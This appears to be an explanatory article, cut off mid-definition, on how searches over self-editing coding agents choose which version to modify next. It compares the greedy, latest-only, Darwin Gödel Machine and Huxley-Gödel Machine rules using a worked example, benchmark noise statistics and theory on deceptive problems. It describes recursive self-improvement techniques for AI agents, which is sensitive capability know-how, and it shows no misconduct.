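# Greedy hill-climbing and open-ended exploration in searches over agent self-modifications

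## Searching for better versions of an agent that edits its own code

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write software and can edit its own source code. Since 2025, several research groups have run such agents in a loop. The agent edits its own code, the surrounding system tests the result on programming problems, and the next edit starts from one of the versions made so far. After a few dozen rounds, the researchers have a family of agents descended from one simple ancestor, and they keep the best.

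In each round, the search picks a version of the agent to edit. Greedy hill-climbing always picks the version with the best score so far, while a cruder variant picks the newest working version. Open-ended exploration can pick any working version, including weak ones. A more recent approach favours versions whose descendants have turned out well. Rounds are expensive under all of these methods, so it is useful to compare how good an agent each produces for the same compute.

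### The scaffold, and one edit to it

A language model only takes in and produces text. To fix a bug in a real project, it needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, that opens files, runs the commands the model asks for, feeds back the results and stops at a sensible point. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changing θ requires training, while changing Σ requires editing code and text, which is usually faster and easier to undo. The self-editing agents discussed here change only Σ, so any gain has to come from using the same model better.

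The starting agent in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a minimal scaffold of one prompt and two tools. (The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help.) One tool was a shell for running commands, and the other was an editor that could only display or overwrite a whole file. To change one line, the model had to write out the entire file again. During the search, one edit gave the editor an optional line range, so the model could view a single passage. A later edit replaced the overwrite command with string replacement. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the swap only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. The agent wrote tests for both changes.

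### From a loop to a tree

In each round of the search, the system picks a parent from the archive of stored versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the failed patch and the tests, and proposes one general improvement in the form of a bug-tracker issue. The parent then works on this issue as it would on any other, but in its own repository. This produces a child, a new version with its own complete scaffold, which the system tests on benchmark tasks. If the child does not compile or can no longer edit code, the system discards it, since a version that cannot edit code cannot edit itself. Otherwise, the system adds the child to the archive with its score. On one benchmark, 51.3% of the children qualified for the archive.

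Because a parent can have several children, and each child can become a parent in turn, repeated rounds grow a tree with the first agent at its root. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, state the aim of the whole exercise in these terms. A search policy π spends a fixed budget growing and testing the tree, then names one version as its final agent, and the quantity to maximise is

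J(π) = E[U(a_final)],

where U is the share of tasks that the final agent solves. Only the last pick counts. A version that scores badly on the way does no harm beyond the compute it used up.

Wang and colleagues also separate three decisions at each step of a search: whether to expand the tree or evaluate a version already in it, which version to expand, and which version to evaluate. Earlier systems tied these together, always making a child and then testing that same child on a batch of tasks. Wang and colleagues object that a child that has failed nine tasks in a row keeps getting tests that could go to an older, more promising version. Their system assigns tests one task at a time. In their main comparison, they allowed each search 800 task evaluations, enough to test 13 versions on 60 tasks each or 80 versions on only 10 each.

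### The benchmarks and their 60-task subsets

Most of the evidence on these searches comes from two sets of programming tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a real bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its patch makes the relevant failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already worked, and it does not see any of these tests. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers, but has since stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks (about 82). The frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the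 original fixes from memory. Absolute scores are therefore somewhat suspect. Memorisation matters less when comparing selection rules than when comparing models, because all the versions in a search share one backbone model and whatever it has memorised.

Polyglot, the other benchmark, consists of smaller exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, mostly solved by writing one file from scratch. The developer of Aider, a popular coding agent, uses Polyglot to test Aider. The public Polyglot leaderboard allows a second attempt after seeing the test results, but Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt.

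Hardly anyone has the budget to run the full benchmarks on every version. Zhang and colleagues first test each new version on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it still works. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues reuse the 60 SWE-bench tasks. According to the published list, 35 come from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, so ten of the benchmark's twelve projects are missing.

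### How far a score on 60 tasks can be trusted

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate p on n independent tasks as √(p(1−p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. At p = 0.5 and n = 60, it is √(0.25/60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points, so a version with a true pass rate of 50% can easily score 40% or 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The costs below are scaled up from the $350 that Zhang and colleagues estimate for 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

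| Tasks | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | 95% range of scores | Rough cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19–81% | $60 |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37–63% | $350 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43–57% | $1,170 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46–54% | $2,900 |

Comparing two versions on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If their results correlate at 0.5, a plausible figure, Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of 6.5 points for the gap between them, instead of 9.1. That is still about four tasks out of 60. The error grows when tasks come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, and a subset from only two software projects may have a milder form of this problem.

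An agent's score varies between runs even when nothing about the agent changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation, and one agent still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks would grow to between four and five points on 60. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, by the power analysis of Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Nine runs of the full benchmark are 4,500 task evaluations, more than five times the 800 that Wang and colleagues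 allowed for an entire search.

Testing in parallel also biases a new version's early scores upward, because easy tasks finish sooner. Wang and colleagues saw many versions pass their first ten tasks and then drop quickly in score, but the effect had almost disappeared by 50 tasks.

### Why the top score is too high

A search picks the highest of dozens of noisy scores, which is likely to belong to a version that was lucky as well as good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect. The largest of 4 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.03 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 16 is 1.77 above. If 16 versions all have a true pass rate of 50% and each is tested on its own 60 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The best version will then score about 50 + 1.77 × 6.5 ≈ 61%,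 a false gain of 11 points. If all 16 are tested on the same tasks, the false gain shrinks, because an easy set raises every score together and does not affect which version scores highest. Run-to-run noise alone would still produce a false gain of about eight points.

Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. In Hu and Tang's model, that fraction is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of true quality among the candidates and e is the noise specific to each score. When s and e are equal, half of the lead disappears on retesting.

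They checked this on language models that rewrite their own instructions, a simpler case than an agent rewriting its code. In each generation the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current one on a small set of selection items. The researchers then measured accuracy on 600 items held out of the search. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. With 64 items, close to the usual number in agent searches, the gap after 11 to 20 generations was about 7 points larger than the starting instruction's gap.

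Once a loop accepts a candidate whose score was inflated by luck, it may also reject later improvements that are real but too modest to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit it, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

### Counting the compute

A fair comparison holds the budget fixed, but researchers measure budgets in several units that do not convert neatly into one another. Expansions count self-edits, and Zhang and colleagues ran 80 per search. Task evaluations count tests. CPU-hours measure reserved machine time, so a system that keeps its processors busy uses fewer CPU-hours even if it runs just as many tests. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, measure the model's own work. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens across 60,000 task runs, or about 430,000 per run.

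Dollar costs also depend on the price of the model, which can outweigh everything else. Zhang and colleagues spent about $5 to run 60 Polyglot tasks with the small model o3-mini, compared with $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks. They estimate that a full SWE-bench search takes two weeks and costs roughly $22,000, and that each of two simplified searches run for comparison cost roughly $10,000. Most of the $22,000 probably went on testing, since 80 children, about half of them fit to take all 60 tasks, require some 2,500 task evaluations, or about $14,000 at the SWE-bench rate. A rule that leaves more children fit for the full set of tasks therefore costs more for the same number of expansions.

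### Build on the best, or on something else

Spending each expansion on the top scorer makes sense when the budget is limited, because it has the most useful code to start from and, since self-modification is itself a coding task, may also be the best at editing. But scores on 60 tasks are noisy, so the top scorer may just be the luckiest. A deeper problem is that, even with exact scores, the best version today may have no good edits left within reach, while a weaker one contains a half-finished idea that would improve its score after two or three more edits.

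Later edits build on earlier ones. In the lineage of Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent, an early edit made the agent check whether its patch had changed any real source file and, if not, try again. A later edit changed this retry loop to collect up to three candidate patches and choose among them using test results. If a search had dropped the early version for a poor score, it would have had to find the loop again elsewhere. A stepping stone is a version worth keeping for what it leads to rather than for its own score.

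Stepping stones look like failures when they first appear, and failures are common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, once the first rewrite had made the easy gains, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the instruction they started from. If a search has 80 expansions and uses ten of them on a branch that leads nowhere, it wastes an eighth of the total.

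## Four rules for choosing the next version to modify

Suppose a search has made six working versions of an agent, tested each on 50 tasks, and can still make more edits. The tree below links each child to its parent and shows how many tasks each version passed. A is the starting agent and B2 is the newest version.

```
A   20/50
├── B   30/50
│   ├── B1  20/50
│   └── B2  18/50
└── C   22/50
    └── C1  29/50
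```

B has the best score, 60%, but both of its children scored much lower. C scored only 44%, but its one child, C1, scored 58%, one task behind B. The four rules below lead to three different choices of which version to edit next.

### Latest-only

Zhang and colleagues ran the latest-only rule as a baseline for their own system. The search keeps one current version at a time. If that version's child can still edit code, the child replaces it. Otherwise, the current version generates another child.

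This choice doesn't depend on scores. The search still has to run tests, because the model that proposes each edit works from the log of a failed task and the researchers need scores to pick a final agent.

In the example, the next parent is B2, the weakest of the six. If the search had followed this rule from the start, it would have produced a chain instead of a tree, since each version would have at most one working child. A harmful edit stays in the code of all later versions until another edit removes it. But lucky scores don't affect which version the rule selects, and the rule allows as many successive edits as the budget permits. With 80 expansions, the search can reach a version 80 edits away from the starting agent.

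### Greedy hill-climbing

SICA, the system that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison introduced in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), follows the greedy rule. Each round has three steps:

1. SICA tests the newest version on every benchmark in its set and stores the results.
2. It looks through all the versions so far and finds the best one.
3. That version edits its own code, which produces the next version.

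The full set contains 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competitive-programming questions from LiveCodeBench, and two custom collections of exercises in editing files and finding definitions in a codebase. Every version attempts all of them, even if it does badly on the early ones.

"Best" does not simply mean the highest score. Robeyns and colleagues rank versions by a utility that also rewards cheap and fast agents:

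U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per task. At these weights, one percentage point of score is worth as much as 20 cents or six seconds. When a run reaches 300 seconds, SICA cancels it and halves its utility. A run that finds the correct answer but hits the time limit therefore has a utility of at most 0.375, less than the 0.5 for a run that gives up immediately and costs nothing.

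The cost and time terms can change which version has the highest utility. In the run that Robeyns and colleagues published, the fourth edit raised the agent's SWE-bench score from 22% to 38%. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64% to 54%, its cost rose from $1.84 to $2.70 per task, and its time rose from 127 to 148 seconds. If the four benchmarks count equally and no run timed out, the new version's utility was about 0.57, compared with 0.60 for the version before it. By this estimate, the greedy rule would not have chosen the new version, even though its SWE-bench gain was the largest in the run up to then.

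The chosen version also uses the results of earlier versions. SICA keeps every earlier version with its scores and gives the editing agent a tool for summarising them. It instructs the agent to look through this history, identify an improvement and implement it. A failed version can therefore influence the next edit without becoming a parent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists four things that stored versions can change: the choice of parent, the diagnosis of what went wrong, the ideas for new edits, and the division of tests among versions. In SICA, stored versions mostly affect the diagnosis and the ideas for new edits.

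This history can also narrow the search. Robeyns and colleagues found that later ideas in a run were often variations on the first ones. When an early idea was poor, such as a fixation on caching open files, later suggestions were often worse too.

If all six versions in the example cost the same and take the same time, the greedy rule picks B. B leads C1 by one task in 50, or 0.01 in utility, so C1 would overtake it if it were a little more than 12 seconds faster per task. Otherwise, B stays the parent until another version beats it. The rule ignores the fact that two of B's children, B1 and B2, have already failed to do so. The third edit can still differ from the first two, because B can read what happened to B1 and B2.

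As printed, SICA's algorithm returns the last version it made, whatever its utility. In the example, that would be B2. When Wang and colleagues later ran SICA for comparison, they selected the version with the best average score instead.

### Sampling from an archive

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the main system of Zhang and colleagues, every working version can become a parent at any time. The system draws one at random, and a version's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

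w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + k)

Here s is the version's score as a fraction and k is the number of its children that can still edit code.

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at a score of 50%. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the factor by 2.5, while going from 70% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.08, so the rule gives the best agents little advantage over other very good ones. This hardly mattered in Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench run, where scores started at 20% and peaked at 50%, but it would matter with today's stronger models.

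The second factor spreads edits across versions. One working child halves a version's weight, and two working children cut it to a third. Broken children do not count, so a version whose edits repeatedly fail to run keeps its full weight and may keep using up expansions. The children's scores do not count either, so two excellent children reduce a version's weight as much as two poor ones.

In the example, B's sigmoid factor is 0.73, and its two children reduce its weight to 0.24. C1 has a factor of 0.69 and no children, so its weight is also 0.69. The six weights add up to 1.67, which gives C1 a 41% chance of being the next parent and B a 15% chance. B1 scored 20 points lower than B but has a 16% chance because it has no children.

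Because of the staged testing, some scores in the formula are based on 10 tasks and others on 60 or 200. On Polyglot, a version is tested beyond the first 10 tasks only if it passes more than 40% of them. A version with a true pass rate of 50% misses this threshold about 38% of the time, and its score is then based on only those 10 tasks. The weight formula doesn't account for the number of tasks, so a version that passed 4 of 10 gets the same weight as one that passed 80 of 200 if they have the same number of children.

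The result also depends heavily on the constants. HyperAgents, a later system in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its edits, offers several selection rules, including a greedy one. According to its documentation page *evolution loop*, one rule resembles the DGM's but centres the sigmoid on the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%, so it can still distinguish between good agents as the whole archive improves. It multiplies the weight of a version with k children by e^(−(k/8)³), which is 0.98 for two children, 0.37 for eight and almost zero for 16. On the six versions here, this formula gives B a 31% chance and C1 a 29% chance. Both formulas favour high scorers with few children, but B's chance differs between them by a factor of two.

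### Pooling the results of descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) of Wang and colleagues evaluates a possible parent by its descendants as well as by its own score. An ancestor together with all its descendants is called a clade, a term Wang and colleagues borrow from the biologist Julian Huxley, after whom they named their system. In the example, B's clade consists of B, B1 and B2, and A's clade is the whole tree.

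What the system would like to know about each version is its clade-metaproductivity:

CMP(a) = E[U(a*)]

Here a* is the version that the search would pick from a's clade once the budget is gone, and U is its true pass rate. The value depends on edits that nobody has made yet, so HGM has to estimate it from the tests so far. It adds up all the passes S(a) and all the failures F(a) in the clade and takes the pass rate:

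estimated CMP(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

For B, this gives (30 + 20 + 18) / 150 = 45%, below its own score of 60%. For C, it gives (22 + 29) / 100 = 51%, above its own 44%. C1 has no descendants, so it stays at 58%. The root gets 139 / 300 = 46%, so B drops from first in the tree to fourth.

The DGM also lowers B's weight, but it does so because B has two children, regardless of their scores. If B1 and B2 had passed 35 and 33 tasks instead of 20 and 18, B's weight in the DGM would still be 0.24, while its pooled rate in HGM would have risen to 65%.

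The estimate is an average over the clade, but it stands in for a quantity that depends on the single version the search would pick. A clade with one excellent version and many poor ones may be worth searching even though its average is low. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing strong versions more often, which gives those versions more weight in the pooled rate. If C1 took another 50 tests and again passed 29, C's pooled rate would rise from 51% to 53%, although neither version had changed.

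#### Drawing a parent

HGM uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible pass rate for each version and picks the version with the highest draw. It does this instead of taking the clade with the highest pooled rate because a rate from a few tests may be far off. The draws come from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Before any tests, the curve is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every pass rate is equally plausible. After S passes and F failures, it becomes Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which peaks at the observed pass rate and narrows as results accumulate. Versions with few tests produce scattered draws, so they sometimes win by chance and get explored.

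HGM adds a multiplier τ, equal to the total budget divided by the budget that remains:

draw for a ~ Beta(τ(1 + S(a)), τ(1 + F(a)))

τ starts at 1, rises to 2 when half the budget is spent, and reaches 10 when a tenth is left. A larger τ narrows every curve, as if the same results had come in several times. Draws are therefore scattered early on, but later they nearly always favour the clade with the best estimate.

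If the six versions belong to a search with a budget of 800 task evaluations, the search has used 300 of them and τ is 800/500 = 1.6. The search then chooses C1 about 83% of the time, C about 15%, and one of the other four the remaining 2%. If the tree looked the same with only 50 evaluations left, τ would be 16 and the search would choose C1 more than 99% of the time.

These odds imply more certainty than the evidence warrants. B's pooled rate has a narrow curve because it rests on 150 tests, but those tests cover only three versions, and only two of them, B1 and B2, came from editing B. The tests measure fairly precisely how good B1 and B2 are. They are a much weaker guide to how good B's next child would be, since one edit can fail where another succeeds.

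The printed pseudocode requires only that "expandable parents exist" and, oddly, does not restrict expansion to versions with test results. Read literally, it would let a new, untested child join the draw. In the example, that child would become the next parent about 40% of the time.

The effect could be larger on a hard benchmark, because τ also multiplies the two 1s in the formula. With a tenth of the budget left, an untested version draws from Beta(10, 10), which centres on 50% and rarely gives a value below 30%. If every tested clade passes about a quarter of its tasks, the untested version is nearly always chosen. HGM also favours untested versions when it chooses which version to test, so the new version's estimate should soon fall.

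#### Editing or testing

HGM decides at every step whether to edit or to test. It makes a new version whenever

N^0.6 ≥ number of versions in the tree,

where N is the number of task evaluations so far, and otherwise it runs one more test. Wang and colleagues took this condition from research on bandit problems, which concern how to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the relevant kind of problem the supply of machines is endless, so the player must also decide when to try a new one. Here a test is another play on a known machine, and an edit brings in a new machine.

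The exponent sets how quickly the tree grows. After 100 tests, the condition allows about 16 versions, and HGM adds another roughly every 10 tests. By 700 tests, it adds one about every 23. With the full budget of 800 tests, it produces about 55 versions and tests each 14 or 15 times on average. With an exponent of 0.5, it would produce about 28 versions and test each about twice as much.

After 300 tests, HGM would therefore have had about 30 versions with ten tests each, instead of the example tree's six versions with 50 each. Most individual versions' scores would be too noisy to be much use, so HGM needs pooling more than the DGM does.

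When the condition calls for a test, HGM again uses Thompson sampling, but with each version's own passes and failures instead of its clade's. The selected version runs one task it has not yet attempted. HGM adds the result to that version's record and to the pooled counts of all its ancestors, so a pass by C1 also improves the estimates for C and A. In the example, B is most likely to get the next test, just ahead of C1, although B has almost no chance of being the next parent.

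Wang and colleagues ran many of these steps at once, starting a new one whenever a processor became free. The search begins by making five edits of the starting agent in parallel. Without them, the early tests would be concentrated on whichever children finished first.

#### Picking the final agent

At the end, HGM goes back to each version's own results to choose a winner. Wang and colleagues describe the winner as the agent "with the highest ε percentile" of its Beta curve. A low percentile is a cautious estimate of the pass rate. For example, a version's true pass rate has a 99% probability of exceeding the 1st percentile. Using a low percentile favours versions with many tests over versions with a short lucky streak. A version that passed 8 of 10 tasks has a 1st percentile of about 43%, slightly below the 44% of a version that passed 30 of 50.

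The formula they print is different. It selects the version with the largest value of

I_ε(1 + passes, 1 + failures),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. This function gives the probability that the true pass rate lies below ε. Maximising it for an ε such as 0.5 would select the version most likely to be bad. Wang and colleagues set ε = 1, and at that value the function equals 1 for every version, so all of them tie. The conference paper that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 has the same formula and the same setting. Most likely they meant the inverse function, with ε = 1 standing for 1%, which matches the description in words and gives a sensible rule.

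On that reading, a search that stopped now would return B. All six versions have 50 tests, so the one with the most passes also has the highest 1st percentile. HGM would make nearly all its edits to C1 and C but still return B. This is deliberate, because the best agent available can still be a poor starting point for finding a better one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also draws parents the way HGM does, but its final step is simpler. It reports the version that solved the most tasks from the set used to steer the search, taking the earliest if several tie, and does not adjust for the chance that a version scored well by luck.

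### The example under all four rules

The table gives the chance that each version becomes the next parent. The HGM column assumes that the search has used 300 of 800 evaluations.

| Version | Own score | Latest-only | Greedy | DGM | Pooled rate of clade | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 46% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 0 | 100% | 15% | 45% | 1% |
| B1 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 16% | 40% | under 1% |
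| B2 | 36% | 100% | 0 | 12% | 36% | under 1% |
| C | 44% | 0 | 0 | 11% | 51% | 15% |
| C1 | 58% | 0 | 0 | 41% | 58% | 83% |

HGM is much closer to a greedy rule here than the DGM is. It gives 98% of its edits to two versions, neither of which is the top scorer, while the DGM gives 44% of its edits to the four versions that scored below 50%. That 44% is a sensible use of edits if stepping stones are common among low scorers, but mostly wasted if they are rare.

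The systems also differ in how they divide tests among versions, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of their selection rules. HGM could score higher because it wastes fewer tests on bad versions, even if its choice of parents were no better.

### Variants

Each of the four rules either reduces a version's results to a single number or ignores them. An alternative is to compare versions task by task. One version dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. An archive of non-dominated versions, often called a Pareto archive, drops a version only when another dominates it.

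*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such an archive to improve written descriptions of a codebase. A language model rebuilds each function from its description, and unit tests check the result. Cheng and colleagues found that a better description of one function could break the code that the model wrote for another. An overall score hides this because a gain on one function cancels a loss on another. SpecForge therefore records a separate pass rate for each function.

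One rule gives a point to the best stored state for each function, splitting the point when several states tie. A state's chance of being chosen as the next parent is proportional to its total points. GEPA, an earlier method for improving prompts, applies the same principle to individual tasks instead of functions.

Applying this rule to the six agents in the example would require a record of which tasks each one passed. B2 passed only 18, but it would stay in the archive if no other version had passed all of those 18. It would get a full point for any task that it alone had passed, while a task that all six passed would give each of them a sixth of a point. The rule protects specialists that would rank low on average score. It is sensitive to noise, because an agent's result on one task is a single pass or fail, and a lucky pass on a hard task earns the full point. Noise is less of a problem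 in SpecForge where several unit tests check each function.

Pooling over clades has also appeared outside self-editing agents. *Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) applies it to the automatic design of heuristics, which are programs that find good but not necessarily perfect solutions to hard problems. Earlier systems searched for heuristics with Monte Carlo tree search, which Lai and colleagues argue settles too early on whatever looks good when few evaluations are available. Their method, which is close to HGM's, combines the results of a node's descendants into a Beta distribution and chooses among nodes by Thompson sampling. They use pooling mainly to keep the search from settling too early, whereas HGM uses it to avoid overrating a high scorer with poor descendants.

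Comparisons between versions can also replace scores. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge compares versions in pairs, and the system fits a Bradley–Terry model to the wins from across the tree. The model gives each version a strength θ such that version i beats version j with probability 1 / (1 + e^(θj − θi)). The resulting ranking determines how often each version becomes a parent. Using a judge can take much less compute than running 50 benchmark tasks, but it introduces the judge's own bias. As *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out, a judge that keeps favouring familiar kinds of edit can cut off the unusual branches that an archive is meant to preserve.

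## What theory and simulation say about the rules

Theory cannot determine how common stepping stones are among coding agents, but it shows the conditions under which each rule would work well.

### Deceptive problems and stepping stones

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs by repeated mutation and selection, call a problem deceptive when seeking a higher score leads a search away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

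A coding agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose version A passes 40% of its tasks and would pass 55% with two new features: a loop that makes several attempts at each task, and a selector that runs tests to pick the best attempt. With only the loop (version R), later attempts overwrite good patches and the pass rate drops to 36%. With only the selector (version S), the agent has just one patch to choose from, so the extra step only wastes time and the pass rate drops to 38%.

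A greedy search makes R and S, both of which score below A, and goes back to editing A. More accurate scores would not help, because A really is better than either child. A is a local optimum, a version that beats everything one step away but is not the best overall. If each version has been tested 50 times and scored at its true rate, the DGM picks R or S as the next parent 83% of the time, and HGM does so about two-thirds of the time. The latest-only rule also gets past this dip in scores because it ignores them.

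A language model can escape the trap more easily than random mutation can, because it can write both features in one edit. If each feature independently has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in an edit, one edit in 100 contains both, and a greedy search with 80 edits finds the pair about 55% of the time. A search that starts from R needs only the selector, which takes ten edits on average.

Lehman and Stanley tested an extreme remedy, novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards behaviour that differs from anything seen before. Compared with a search guided by the objective, it took significantly fewer evaluations to produce robot controllers that reached the goal in a deceptive maze, and its simulated two-legged robots walked significantly further. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search is feasible because many different programs behave identically, and that it leads to complex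 behaviour because the simple behaviours are eventually no longer new. They also warn that it will not solve every problem.

Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009) came closer to studying self-improvement in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, where they tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. At first, a network can raise its score more easily without learning, so evolution tends to settle on networks that never learn. A search over coding agents could likewise favour edits that help the agent solve a few more tasks over edits that make it better at improving itself. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less the score helps the search choose a direction.

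The DGM does not measure novelty, and its weights still favour high scores. It more closely resembles Go-Explore, a method for learning tasks with rare or misleading rewards. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues describe a household robot that earns rewards for getting closer to a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end. They blame two faults in earlier methods: detachment, where the algorithm loses track of promising places, and derailment, where its random exploratory moves keep it from getting back to them. Go-Explore stores the states it has visited, picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and only then explores. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house one room after another.

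On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long gaps between rewards, Go-Explore's trained players averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On Pitfall, they averaged 6,954, while earlier methods scored nothing under the same conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, but Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in about 20 million frames.

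A search can return to an old version of a coding agent just by loading its stored code, so derailment is not a concern. A greedy rule still risks detachment. But Go-Explore's success depended on exploration that took little compute. It could hit a great many dead ends in twenty million frames, while Zhang and colleagues were limited to 80 edits. Go-Explore also groups similar states into cells and keeps only the best route to each. The DGM has no such grouping, so ten near-identical weak agents take up ten places in its archive.

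### Smooth problems and small budgets

Now suppose there are no traps. One edit in five adds two points to the pass rate, whichever version it starts from, and no improvement interferes with another. A search that makes all 80 edits to its best version finds 16 improvements and gains 32 points. In the six-version example, the DGM made 44% of its edits to versions scoring below 50%. If a search used the same share on versions far behind the leader, it would have about 45 edits left for the leader, enough for nine improvements and 18 points. The other 35 edits would only help weak versions catch up.

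Noise weakens this argument only a little. It often makes a greedy search pick the wrong version as its best, but on a smooth problem that version is usually nearly as good as the true best.

Together, the two examples give a rough estimate of how common stepping stones must be for editing weak versions to be worthwhile. On the smooth problem, editing the leader gains 0.4 points per edit on average. Editing a stepping stone like R, which has a one-in-ten chance per edit of producing a version 15 points above the leader, gains an average of 1.5. Editing a randomly chosen weak version is then worthwhile only if more than about one in four weak versions is a stepping stone. Once only one edit in 50 to the leader still helps, one in 40 is enough. An archive is therefore most useful late in a search, when the leader has stalled, and a short search may end before then.

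Nobody can tell in advance whether a problem is deceptive. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem by the outcome, as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They report that some researchers thought the field overemphasised deception, while another concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a small student project, found that novelty search could be slow in mazes without outer walls, where it can keep finding new places far from the goal. Combining novelty with the objective worked better there than either alone. The DGM's formula is also a compromise, but it rewards agents for having few children instead of for behaving differently.

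### The Gödel machine

A search would not need an archive if it could see where each edit eventually leads. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with this kind of foresight. It starts with ordinary code for its task, plus a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. The proof searcher works through pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a candidate proof that the rewrite is worth making. The program rewrites itself only when it has proved that

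u(switch now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching),

where u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that the Gödel machine is not a greedy hill-climber, even though it considers one rewrite of its own code at a time. The machine accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting, and the value of waiting includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. If a small gain now would block a larger one later, making the rewrite now is not better than waiting, so a sound proof system cannot prove that it is. The machine can also accept a rewrite that lowers performance in the short run, if it proves that later gains will outweigh the loss. In a relaxed version, the machine also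 accepts rewrites that it can prove are no worse than waiting.

"Globally optimal" here is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must miss some real improvements, and with limited time it misses many others. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, where the benefit over a long life clearly outweighs the time needed to make the switch. The effect of editing a coding agent's prompt, by contrast, depends on how a large language model will respond to the new text. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that, so the DGM and HGM run tests instead.

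The Gödel machine also keeps a single program rather than an archive of alternatives. Its only protection against local optima is considering a change's later consequences before making it.

### Theorem 1 of the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues connect this ideal to their own search. They set CMP beside a broader quantity, global metaproductivity (GMP). With T as the current tree, π as the search policy and a as the version that the search edits next, its definition is

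GMP(T, a) = E[U(the version that π picks from the whole final tree)]

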